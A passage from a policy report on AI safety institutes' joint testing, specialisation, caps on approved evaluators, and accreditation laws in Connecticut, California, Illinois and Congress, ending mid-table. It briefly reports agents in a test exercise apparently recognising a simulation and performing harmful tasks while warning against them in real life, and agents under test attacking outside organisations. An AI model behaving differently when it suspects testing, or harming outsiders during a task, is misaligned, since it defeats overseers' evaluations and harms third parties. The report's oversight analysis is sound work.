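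Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. Direct access would be fairly easy to arrange for open models such as Gemma 2 27B, which can run on a single high-end data-centre chip. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team, and the main resource missing from the public record is dedicated computing power. Giving every member its own strand would be harder because an exercise with ten strands would be unwieldy, but the Network could rotate leadership between exercises.

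A country doesn't need a fully staffed institute to run tests. Australia did not yet have a safety institute at the time of the July exercise, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists four outside organisations that made technical contributions: the national science agency's Data61 unit, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and an institute at the University of New South Wales. The Kenyan government could work with universities or companies in the same way if someone paid for the computing.

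### The best-practice document of 2026

In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four main areas of advice:

- Evaluators should define what they want to learn before choosing a benchmark.
- They should make results comparable by paying attention to the settings used to generate responses and the criteria used to score them.
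- They should keep refining their prompts and tools until the test gives a fair picture of what the model can do.
- They should keep proper logs and look for faults in the test itself.

This advice addresses the problems in the joint exercises well. An evaluator that followed it would report the temperature, choose the token limit deliberately and have a good chance of noticing if a challenge named the wrong file. The document complements the American guidance in NIST AI 800-2 and adds recommendations for third-party evaluators. A developer or customer could also use it to question an evaluator about its methods.

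Three institutes published separate papers on questions the Network had left open in February. Singapore considered how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and users, rather than just the model. Canada argued that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, break a model's safeguards or spoil a test. France recommended that when time, computing power and expertise are short, evaluators first ask which decision the evaluation will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

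France's advice would help prevent institutes from running tests simply because they know how to. The risk is that a light test may miss abilities that take time and money to draw out of a model. Institutes should use a negative result from such a test to set priorities, not as evidence of safety.

The largest gap in the Network's guidance is on agents. After Seoul, the Network still listed agentic capabilities as a subject for further guidance, a year after completing its joint exercise on agents. That summer's accidents, in which agents under test attacked outside organisations, made this guidance more urgent. UK AISI's account also mentions no rules on when one member should accept another's results.

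### The case for specialisation

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which the Washington think tank CSIS published just before the Network's first meeting, argues that members could save time, staff and money by coordinating their roles and avoiding duplicate research. It also points out that officials who attend meetings and agree on protocols have less time to test models.

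Specialisation by language makes the most sense, because testing requires people who understand the language, and Kenya can find Kiswahili speakers more easily than the UK can. It also saves considerable reviewing time. In the second exercise, the full set of 699 prompts produced 1,398 responses per language from the two models. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 117 hours, or three working weeks, before anyone checked the reviewer's decisions. Asking several countries to repeat this for every language would waste scarce skills. An institute assigned a language should also have a say in the tasks and the scoring, since an outsider could easily miss a problem such as the expired copyright in Canada.

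Specialisation by risk could save even more, but it is also more dangerous. If the Network's ten members each covered the same five kinds of risk, they would need 50 teams. With one specialist institute for each risk, they would need only five, but a single accident or dispute could leave a risk uncovered. UK AISI, which led the cybersecurity work in both later exercises, had to pause its riskiest cyber tests for about nine weeks in 2026. If the other members had relied on it completely, nobody in the Network could have run such tests during that time.

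Assigning two institutes to each of the five risks would require ten teams, compared with fifty for full duplication. The second team should build some of its own tests, so that the two teams don't share blind spots, and should get access to the models in a different way.

The Network already has an informal version of this specialisation. Singapore leads on languages and common misuse, the UK leads on cybersecurity, and Australia and Canada led a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content. This division probably reflects what each institute was good at or interested in, which is a sensible way to begin. It has not given any subject a clear backup institute, although Australia and the EU AI Office gained some experience by running cyber tests in July 2025. The US did not join that exercise, but the testers used software that CAISI had written for Cybench. CAISI could therefore be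 a strong second team in cybersecurity if it took part again.

Members could instead divide the work by function, with some institutes building tests, others running them and others reviewing the results. This is efficient for a single exercise but a poor long-term plan. Reviewers who never run a model may not learn to recognise a broken tool or an unsuitable setting, and an institute that only runs tests built by others may not notice when those tests measure the wrong thing.

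In 2024 CFG proposed dividing the work within the EU rather than among the Network's members. It suggested that the AI Office might do better to focus on regulation and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body, perhaps as part of a "CERN for AI" modelled on Europe's shared physics laboratory. The AI Office's slow hiring gave CFG good reason for concern, but within a year the office had run its own cyber tests in the joint exercise. It still needs people with that experience, even if a separate laboratory does most of the testing, because a regulator that cannot judge an evaluation will struggle to defend a decision based on it.

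Every country has some reasons to keep a general testing capacity. It may need to test systems that only its own government uses, work with secrets it cannot share, or respond to an incident before a foreign specialist is available. These needs do not justify ten institutes that each cover the full range of UK AISI's work. A small team that can run existing tests and recognise when it needs outside help would meet most of them and leave the rest of each member's budget for its speciality.

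### Accepting another institute's result

Specialisation saves money only if the other members use the specialist's results. If they don't, a developer might still face ten different tests in ten countries, which CSIS warns could become a barrier to trade. CSIS wants governments to share a measuring scale but choose for themselves the level of safety they require. For example, Japan could accept UK AISI's finding that a model had completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and still decide whether that was too dangerous. Governments can agree on a shared scale much more easily than on a common verdict that a model is safe.

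Scale AI and the American institute made an early attempt to reduce repeated tests. Scale's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* announced that the two would develop evaluations together. Developers could then choose to test a model once with Scale and share the results with the network of institutes, but the announcement did not commit the institutes to accepting those results.

CSIS compares the institutes' possible future role with that of the American road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars. The comparison shows how useful a trusted public test can be, but it makes testing AI look easier than it is. Unlike a car, an AI agent may recognise a test and behave differently. In the July exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least seven English cases in which an agent appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, and some agents carried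 out harmful tasks while warning against doing the same in real life. A developer can also change a model's behaviour overnight with a new system prompt, so any accepted result would need to identify the exact version and settings.

An institute that repeats part of a foreign test before relying on the result has to decide how many tasks to rerun. If the pass rate were near 50%, rerunning 30 tasks would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A sample that size could expose a badly broken test but not a modest bias. Rerunning 100 tasks would reduce the margin to about 10 points. The institute would also need to check some of the automated scores by hand, preferably in each language, since both joint exercises found large differences between languages.

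The Network's members have already accepted one another's judgement on a small scale. Institutes from Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's review of the English responses in July 2025, but most of the work in other languages received much less outside checking. When Canada reported how safely the agents behaved in Farsi, the other members largely had to accept its judgement. The Network could ask a second group of speakers to review a sample of responses in each language, and it could publish how often the two groups disagree.

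## Limits on who may evaluate: cost control or lost coverage

If institutes accepted one another's results, fewer organisations would have to test each model. Some laws and practices reduce the number more directly, by restricting who may evaluate. Supporters say these limits save scarce expertise and developers' time, and give fewer people access to secrets. Critics answer that leaving risks untested exposes people to harm, and that those people usually had no say in the decision.

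### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Who applies it | Whom it excludes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical cap | A public authority | Anyone who applies after the places are full, however good | Connecticut's pilot scheme |
| Competence test | A public authority or accreditor | Applicants who cannot prove their skill | EU approval of medical-device certifiers |
| Security clearance | A government, sometimes a developer | People or organisations that fail vetting | Tests that use secret national security material |
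| Developer's choice | The developer | Anyone the company does not invite | Most tests of unreleased models |

A numerical cap can exclude a competent and trustworthy organisation because the places are full. A competence test admits every evaluator who passes, but it can keep out good newcomers if it requires years of experience or expensive paperwork. A security clearance makes sense for a tester who handles secret material, but not for one who checks a public chatbot's answers in Kiswahili. A developer can also turn away a competent and trustworthy evaluator without giving a reason.

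When several limits apply at once, the tightest one determines how many organisations can evaluate a model. Suppose 20 organisations are competent, 10 of them have clearance, a state approves 5 and a developer admits 2. If the state raised its cap to 10, still only 2 could test that developer's models. For unreleased frontier models, the tightest limit is normally the developer's choice of whom to admit.

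### Connecticut's five verifiers

In 2026, Connecticut capped the number of independent verification organisations that its Department of Consumer Protection may approve. The cap first appeared in SB 5, a broad AI and online safety bill that Governor Lamont signed, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* reports. The legislature then moved it to HB 5222, which became the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). Section 47 of that act directs the department to approve "not more than five" organisations, and Section 67 repeals the earlier provision.

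A bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls the two versions substantially similar. Under SB 5, the pilot would have run from July 2027 to June 2030, and the department would have signed a memorandum with each verifier, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). Under the final version, the pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, without the memorandum.

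Neither the enacted text, the Office of Legislative Research's analysis, nor the press release welcoming the law from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, explains why the limit is five. The most likely reason is administrative. This is a pilot, and the department must run it "within available appropriations", so it cannot count on new money. Each application must set out the harms covered, an acceptable level of risk for each, the measurements, the audit methods, the staff's qualifications and the safeguards against conflicts of interest. Five verifiers are enough to compare several approaches, and a small office could still supervise them.

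Under the cap, a sixth organisation can still test any model it can access, but its report does not give the developer the legal benefit that comes with verification. If a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by a verified model, the developer may present the verification as evidence, provided the harm falls within the verifier's approved scope. The evidence creates no presumption in the developer's favour, and it is not admissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case. A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

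The effect on coverage depends on how the department fills the five places. Fathom describes a system in which the state sets the safety goals and verifiers decide how to check whether they are met. Under the enacted text, however, applicants choose which harms to cover and propose the acceptable level of risk, and the department decides whom to approve. The act does not require the five verifiers to cover different harms, nor does it specify how to choose among more than five good applicants. Five privacy specialists could therefore take every place and leave physical injury without a verifier. The department can avoid this by choosing verifiers that cover different harms.

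### The case for limits and the replies

One argument for limiting the number of evaluators is that experts are scarce. If ten new firms each hire two specialists from existing teams, the field may end up with more organisations but fewer that can run a difficult test. This danger is real, but a cap is a poor remedy, because a cap of five would exclude no competent organisation if there were only four, and would exclude three that could have helped if there were eight. A competence test that requires a minimum team size would keep teams from becoming too small without turning away strong applicants.

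New entrants may also employ people that existing evaluators would not, such as interviewers or staff who know how a hospital or benefits office works. Kalkar and colleagues want governments to pay for training and certification, and suggest that evaluators prove their skills in independent proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. These measures would take longer than setting a cap but would make experts less scarce.

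Developers' time is a better reason for a limit, because a company must give technical support to every evaluator it admits. But this justifies limiting how many evaluators work on one model, not how many may enter the market. A developer that needs two evaluators takes only slightly longer to choose them from a list of 30 than from a list of 5. Standard contracts would save time however long the list is.

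Security also depends on how many organisations see sensitive material, not how many are approved as evaluators. Suppose each organisation with deep access has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, an invented figure. Five such organisations have about a 5% chance of at least one leak, and 20 have an 18% chance. If an authority approves 20 evaluators but only two of them see the sensitive material, the chance is about 2%. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that approves evaluators also check their physical and computer security, and that controlled "data vaults" restrict copying. Clearance requirements can then depend on the material each evaluator sees, so a tester who needs only ordinary access to a model does not have to qualify for access to its weights.

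Requiring a national clearance can exclude far more people than is needed to protect the secret. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. The request did not depend on the institute's skill, and the institute already handled sensitive national security work.

The last argument is that evaluators competing for clients may become lenient. Brundage and colleagues worry about developers shopping for favourable auditors, and they want standard terms of engagement to prevent it. A cap gives developers fewer evaluators to choose from, but a developer needs only two to play one off against the other. If an authority assigned the evaluator, the developer could not shop, however many evaluators were on the list.

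Opponents of limits argue that when approved evaluators have more work than they can do, developers must wait or go without a test, and the evaluators can charge more. A 50% increase would add about $67,000 to the earlier estimate of $135,000 in staff costs for one evaluation. A frontier developer would barely notice that, but a small company might decide not to seek verification.

Overloaded evaluators will also tend to choose the work they know best or that pays best, which probably won't include testing for rare languages or everyday harms. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. By contrast, they say, a draft bill from Anthropic would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophe, such as one that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A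 hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants would fall far below that threshold, and no approved evaluator would examine it if they all specialised in catastrophes.

Finally, a short list makes everyone depend on the organisations on it. Losing one evaluator in five removes a fifth of the capacity on average, or all of it in a field that only that evaluator covered. One supplier's mistake can also spread, as it did in 2026 when Irregular's faulty test scenario caused accidents for two competing developers.

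### Hospitals that must prove a need

No one has measured these effects for AI evaluators, but other fields have restricted entry for decades. Many American states require hospitals and other health providers to get a "certificate of need" before they open or expand significantly. New York passed the first such law in 1964. The laws were meant to prevent expensive duplication, concentrate difficult procedures in hospitals that perform them often, and stop new competitors from taking only the patients who can pay.

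Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, reviewed 90 articles and used the most credible estimates to calculate the laws' national costs and benefits for 2008. The expected costs were $3.9 billion and the expected benefits $3.6 billion, a net loss of $302 million a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from a net gain of about $3.6 billion to a net loss of about $6.0 billion. There is a 54% chance that the benefits exceed the costs, but the expected result is still a loss because the largest plausible losses are greater than the largest plausible gains.

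Results also differ across individual studies. Of 27 studies of access to care, 16 found that the laws reduced it, 9 that they improved it and 2 that they made no difference. Three studies found fewer deaths, three found more and five found no effect. Nearly all of these mortality studies covered heart surgery, where concentrating patients in fewer hospitals has the best chance of helping. Conover and Bailey's weighted estimate is that the laws prevented 1.1 deaths per 1,000 bypass patients. They gave little weight to an older study of a wider range of procedures, which found mortality 6% higher than expected in states with strict rules.

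In states with strict laws, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, spent 1.8% less. But the same research found no significant effect on total health spending, so Conover and Bailey assume that other payers' costs rose enough to cancel the saving. This is particularly relevant to evaluation because a limit can appear to control costs for one payer while others make up the difference.

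Conover and Bailey's search stopped in 2010, they did not formally score the quality of each study, and the only loss of access they could put a dollar value on was patients' time. Still, the evidence shows that economists could study one entry limit for decades without establishing that it saved money. That does not mean entry limits fail in general, but it should make confident claims about caps on AI evaluators less persuasive.

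The comparison with AI is strongest on the value of experience. A team that has tested 20 models probably notices things that a team testing its first will miss, just as a busy surgical unit may learn faster than a quiet one. But surgeons usually find out whether their patients survived, while an evaluator may never learn what it overlooked. Duplication can also be more useful in AI evaluation, because a second evaluator with different methods can find flaws that the first one missed, whereas an unneeded second operating theatre stands idle.

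### Medical-device certifiers in Europe

In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. To do this work, a body must pass a competence test. When the EU replaced its old device directives with stricter regulations, existing bodies had to qualify again, and at first far fewer were ready than had worked under the old rules. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the bodies' association, counts 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. By early 2026 there were 53, including those that certify only laboratory tests, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *20th NB survey* (2026).

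A long queue formed in the meantime. In November 2022, open applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one, according to *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022). More than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by the end of 2024. By February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications under the new device regulation. Notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates and rejected 650 applications, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. If each application leads to one certificate, about 55% were still open.

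The shortage of notified bodies explains only part of the queue. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system and product together, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58% of that time. In a 15-month case, the notified body would have it for just over six months, so working twice as fast would save about three months.

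Incomplete applications caused 39% of refusals. Another 26% of refusals were for applications outside what the body had permission to certify. Some of those applicants may have chosen the wrong body, but a total count of evaluators can still hide gaps in what they cover.

The stricter rules would have slowed certification even with plenty of notified bodies. A study for the European Commission found that more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the rules, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. Nobody can say how much of the delay came from the fall in the number of notified bodies, because the regulations applied across the EU and no similar group of countries adopted the new requirements while keeping the old bodies.

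Capacity did recover, with RAPS reporting that the total number of certificates rose from 5,727 to 11,292 in 2024 and to 16,453 in 2025. But much of the work went to a few bodies. In Team-NB's survey, 41 bodies had issued 17,260 certificates by the end of 2025. Two had issued more than 1,000 each, six had issued between 300 and 1,000 each, and the other 33 had issued fewer than 300. Even if each of those 33 had issued 299, the eight largest would account for 43% of the total. Approving another small body may therefore shorten the queue less than helping a large one to hire.

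A shortage of AI evaluators would leave models untested rather than delay their release, because most frontier developers can release a model without an outside evaluation. A shortage of device certifiers causes delays because a manufacturer generally cannot sell a device that needs a certificate until it has one. AI models also change faster than devices. At an average of two months between models, a developer would release six to nine of them during a review that took 13 to 18 months.

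### A third credit-rating agency

The fear that competition makes evaluators lenient has some support from finance. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until the late 1990s, when a third agency, Fitch, began to expand. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

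Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in air, water and road transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies behaved as competition increased, controlling for fixed differences between industries and for yearly changes common to all industries.

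Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the bonds' market yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. One version of the analysis compared industries at the 25th and 75th percentiles of Fitch's share. At the 25th percentile, where competition was weaker, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments, compared with 2.2 times at the 75th percentile.

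Becker and Milbourn think that competition weakened the value of a good reputation. An agency has a reason to be honest, even if it loses a client, when honesty will bring it profits later, but a new rival reduces those future profits. They also considered whether Fitch had expanded in industries where default was hard to predict. Companies' accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch had expanded, which makes that explanation less likely. The references in *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* include a later article that re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share, so the result should not be treated as settled.

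More competition does not always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market. Other research found that competition improved stock analysts' work. Investors who use analysts' reports pay for them indirectly, and the analysts' short-term predictions soon prove right or wrong. Competition seems most likely to do damage where the rated company pays for the rating and errors take years to show.

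Frontier evaluation has both of those problems to some degree, and developers may find it easier to shop for a lenient evaluator than bond issuers did to shop for a lenient rating agency. Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the US, whether or not the issuer paid, because they could work from public accounts. A developer can prevent a strict evaluator from testing an unreleased model by refusing access. Evaluators also have very few potential clients. An evaluator that earned its income equally from five developers would lose 20% of it if one left.

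The three rating agencies all answered the same question about the same company, but a new AI evaluator may answer one that nobody else has asked, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Telugu. Some evaluators are also funded by donations or public money, so they face less pressure to please a client. The study supports making evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge, however many evaluators there are. It compares two strong agencies with three, so it doesn't support choosing five verifiers over ten.

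### A capacity example

A cap on evaluators causes a queue if the rules require more assessments in a year than the approved evaluators can complete. Their capacity is the number of approved evaluators multiplied by the number of assessments each can complete in a year, and the shortfall is the number of required assessments minus that capacity.

In the earlier example, five developers each release six models a year. A standard assessment occupies a team of five for 20 business days, so a team could complete about 12 a year. If the team spends a third of its time building and updating tests, a share that is assumed rather than measured, it completes eight. Five evaluators with one team each could then complete 40 assessments a year. An audit of a whole company is also assumed to take as much work as four standard assessments.

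| Rule for the five developers | Standard assessments a year | Evaluators needed | Shortfall with five evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company audit a year | 20 | 3 | None |
| A company audit every six months | 40 | 5 | None |
| One test of each new model | 30 | 4 | None |
| Four tests of each new model, one per risk category | 120 | 15 | 80 |
| The same, with a quarter of the tests repeated | 150 | 19 | 110 |

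The first row uses the assessment frequency in an Illinois law that takes effect in 2028, and the second uses the frequency in a bill in Congress. Five evaluators could meet either requirement, though the second would take all their time. If every new model needed a test in each risk category, they could do only a third of the work. If developers had to wait for the tests before releasing their models, the evaluators would need two years to clear the 80 assessments left over from the first year, even if no new models appeared. If developers could release the models without waiting, two-thirds of the tests would never happen.

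Specialisation makes the problem slightly worse. Each of the four risk categories needs 30 assessments a year, which takes four evaluators, so the total rises from 15 evaluators to 16. A pathogen specialist with a free month cannot spend it assessing whether people are becoming addicted to a chatbot. If none of the five approved evaluators covers addiction, none of them can do that work, whatever their total capacity.

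A cap on the number of organisations does not limit their staff, however. Five evaluators with three teams each could carry out all 120 assessments. That would remove the queue, but it would require the firms to hire and train ten more teams, and it would make everyone more dependent on the same five firms. Demand in Connecticut is very hard to predict. The pilot is not limited to frontier models, so hundreds of companies could take part, but participation is voluntary and the legal benefit is modest, so almost none may join.

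Requiring fewer assessments is another way to save money. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a company might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and that only the screening might need an independent check. Exempting low-risk uses saves evaluators' time without excluding any evaluators, but somebody must judge the risk before anyone has tested the system.

### When a developer finds no evaluator

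A shortage of evaluators can also excuse a developer from independent testing. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for the most advanced models to be tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as by their developers. A developer may skip the independent tests if it searches early, for example through a public call, and still cannot appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The code also waives independent testing for models that are at least as safe as one already assessed.

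Some such exception is necessary, since a developer cannot hire an evaluator that does not exist. But the code leaves the developer to decide whether an evaluator is suitable. The evaluator must have expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, adequate information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. These requirements are reasonable, but a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny has a motive to read them strictly. A tight cap or slow approval process elsewhere would also make its search for an evaluator more likely to fail.

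The AI Office could reduce that risk by asking for the text of the call, the list of organisations that replied and the reason for rejecting each one. The developer would find it hard to claim that no competent evaluators existed if several had applied. If nobody had applied, the office would know of a gap that public money might fill.

### Which limits save money

A cap on the number of evaluators per model is the limit most likely to save money, because each additional evaluator takes up engineers' time and may repeat earlier work. Restricting the most sensitive material to a few cleared testers also makes sense, because it reduces the chance of a very expensive leak. Neither measure stops other organisations from testing different models or released products.

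A competence test can also save money by preventing worthless evaluations and the false confidence they create. The European experience suggests governments should approve enough evaluators before they make evaluations compulsory, and should check which risks and languages those evaluators cover. Provisional approval for narrow work would help newcomers. For example, a group that can test safeguards in Kiswahili well should not have to show that it can also run a cyber range.

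A cap on the number of verifiers mainly saves the supervising office's time. If one more official, at an assumed cost of $150,000 a year, could oversee five more verifiers, capping the number at five instead of ten would save about the price of a single evaluation. That saving makes sense in a pilot with no guaranteed budget. But if a permanent scheme turned away competent applicants, the losses from missing tests could easily exceed the saving, and would fall mostly on users and bystanders.

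A developer that can choose its evaluators may save a good deal of time, and one that knows its own weaknesses may choose well. But the company can also leave out the evaluator most likely to find an embarrassing flaw. It then avoids delay and embarrassment, while the people exposed to the flaw bear the harm. Of the four limits, this one shifts the most burden onto others, and it can take effect without a law.

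Connecticut can measure the effects of its cap when it evaluates the pilot. The department must do so by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot begins, using criteria from an institute at the University of Connecticut. The act suggests criteria such as industry participation, economic growth and whether the verification standards work. It does not mention how many qualified applicants the department turned away, how long developers waited, what they paid or which harms no verifier covered. The institute can add these measures, but it would need to start collecting the data when the first applications arrive.

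## Accrediting and licensing evaluators

Testing evaluators' competence requires people who are able to judge it. In autumn 2026, Kalkar and colleagues wrote that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying or accrediting AI evaluators existed. By then, California had passed a law to designate them, Illinois had required developers to hire auditors, and members of Congress had proposed a federal licence.

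### Four forms of recognition

An evaluator can have several kinds of official standing, and each tells the reader of its report something different:

- Registration puts an evaluator's name and details on a public list. The reader can find out who did the work and where to complain, but not whether the evaluator is any good.
- Certification shows that an individual has passed an exam or demonstrated certain skills. It does not show that the person had enough time or information for a particular job.
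- Accreditation shows that an outside body has checked an organisation's competence and impartiality for a defined kind of work. The organisation may still do one job badly.
- A licence is legal permission to work. It tells the reader that an authority has set a minimum standard and can stop an evaluator that falls below it.

Lawmakers don't always use the words this way. From 2029, California will bar unregistered auditors from carrying out certain AI audits, so its register will work like a licence without an exam. The state's separate "designation" of verifiers is voluntary but includes a check of competence, which makes it closer to accreditation. A bill in Ohio would create a "licence" that evaluators would not need in order to work. Anyone who relies on an evaluator's title therefore has to look up what the evaluator did to get it.

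Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential for individuals, modelled on those of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Holders of one of that association's certificates must renew it every two years. A leading developer releases about 12 models in that time, so an evaluator's certificate could still be valid when much of the knowledge behind it is out of date.

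### Who checks the checker

Suppose a school wants to know whether an AI tutor is safe for its pupils. It reads an evaluator's report and trusts it because another body has approved the evaluator. The school must then also trust that body, which is further removed from the tutor than the evaluator is.

Other fields check the bodies that oversee testers and auditors in one of two ways. Accreditors of testing laboratories inspect one another under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. In US company auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the PCAOB, and Congress can question or replace both.

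Adding layers of oversight doesn't necessarily make evaluations more reliable. An accreditor mostly reads what evaluators have written, and the accreditor's own supervisor reads what the accreditor has written. If an evaluator never tested an AI tutor with real children, further supervision can't supply the missing evidence. Someone at one of these levels has to repeat a sample of the evaluator's original work.

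Kalkar and colleagues also propose that the body that approves evaluators should not evaluate AI systems itself, because it would then be judging its own competitors. This body need not be a government agency. ABET, the American accreditor of engineering and computing degrees, for example, is a non-profit that relies on expert reviewers, published criteria and formal appeals.

### California's two laws

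California enacted both of its laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, criteria and procedures for suspension. The text sets no deadline for evaluators to obtain the designation, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as one.

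An applicant must show its qualifications and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Designation can end for six kinds of failing, including misleading statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The enacted text does not expressly require an applicant to prove that its methods work, although the agency could add that requirement when it writes the criteria.

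No developer has to hire an IVO, and the incentive to do so shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version would have given a developer with a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later one created only a presumption that such a developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. Another version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have set up a state commission on AI standards and covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but neither provision survived.

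The companion law, AB 1405, creates the register of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Capability tests like those METR runs would probably fall outside this definition unless they formed part of such an audit.

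Registered auditors must file a standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. This is the closest either law comes to requiring evidence about the methods. But an auditor that makes no such claim need not give a basis, and the law does not assign anyone to check the stated basis before the auditor starts work.

The conduct rules are stronger. An auditor may not review its own work or assign to an audit a former employee of the audited company who was responsible for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months. Its report must describe anything within its scope that it failed to assess and any important gaps in its access. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the report and independence rules, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. This avoids duplicate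 supervision, but the board may know little about testing AI.

Registration fees could also keep some auditors out of the field. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 84 auditors registered, the number of specialist assurance firms that the British government's study found, recovering the full cost would require fees of about $60,000 to $119,000 each. With 500 auditors, the fees would be $10,000 to $20,000. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the state may charge less, and a lower fee for small non-profits would make it much easier for them to stay in the field.

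### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois took the opposite approach in July 2026, when it made audits compulsory without saying who approves the auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

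The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer judges whether a candidate meets these conditions, and if it judges badly, the state may find out only when it reads the report.

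Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* that the profession needed to carry out the audit doesn't exist, since there is no licence, register or disciplinary board. They run an AI assurance company and would gain if such a profession were created, but they are right that it is missing. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but lack experience with frontier models, while specialist evaluators know the models but lack experience with that kind of checking.

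The law bars financial interests but expressly allows payment for the audit. The column therefore overstates the restriction when it also says that research relationships with developers are the one arrangement the law forbids. Holding shares in a developer would disqualify an evaluator, but testing the developer's model without payment probably would not.

The Illinois audit is also limited in scope. It mainly checks whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework. Suppose a company's framework promised to test once a year whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. The company could release six models between tests and still keep that promise. An auditor might criticise the company's internal controls, but the act does not clearly require the auditor to assess whether the promise was good enough.

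Both federal proposals would address that weakness by licensing evaluators to judge the safety measures themselves. The earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a discussion draft from June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would license the IVOs and that large developers would have to retain them for audits and assessments. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime".

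The draft's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and Lori Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Obernolte's office presents it as part of the same legislative framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would give the licensing power to an under secretary in the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, licensed IVOs would assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed. A separate auditor would certify that the company follows it. This division is sensible because judging a plan for preventing biological attacks requires different skills from checking whether staff carried it out.

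| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who approves evaluators | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No |
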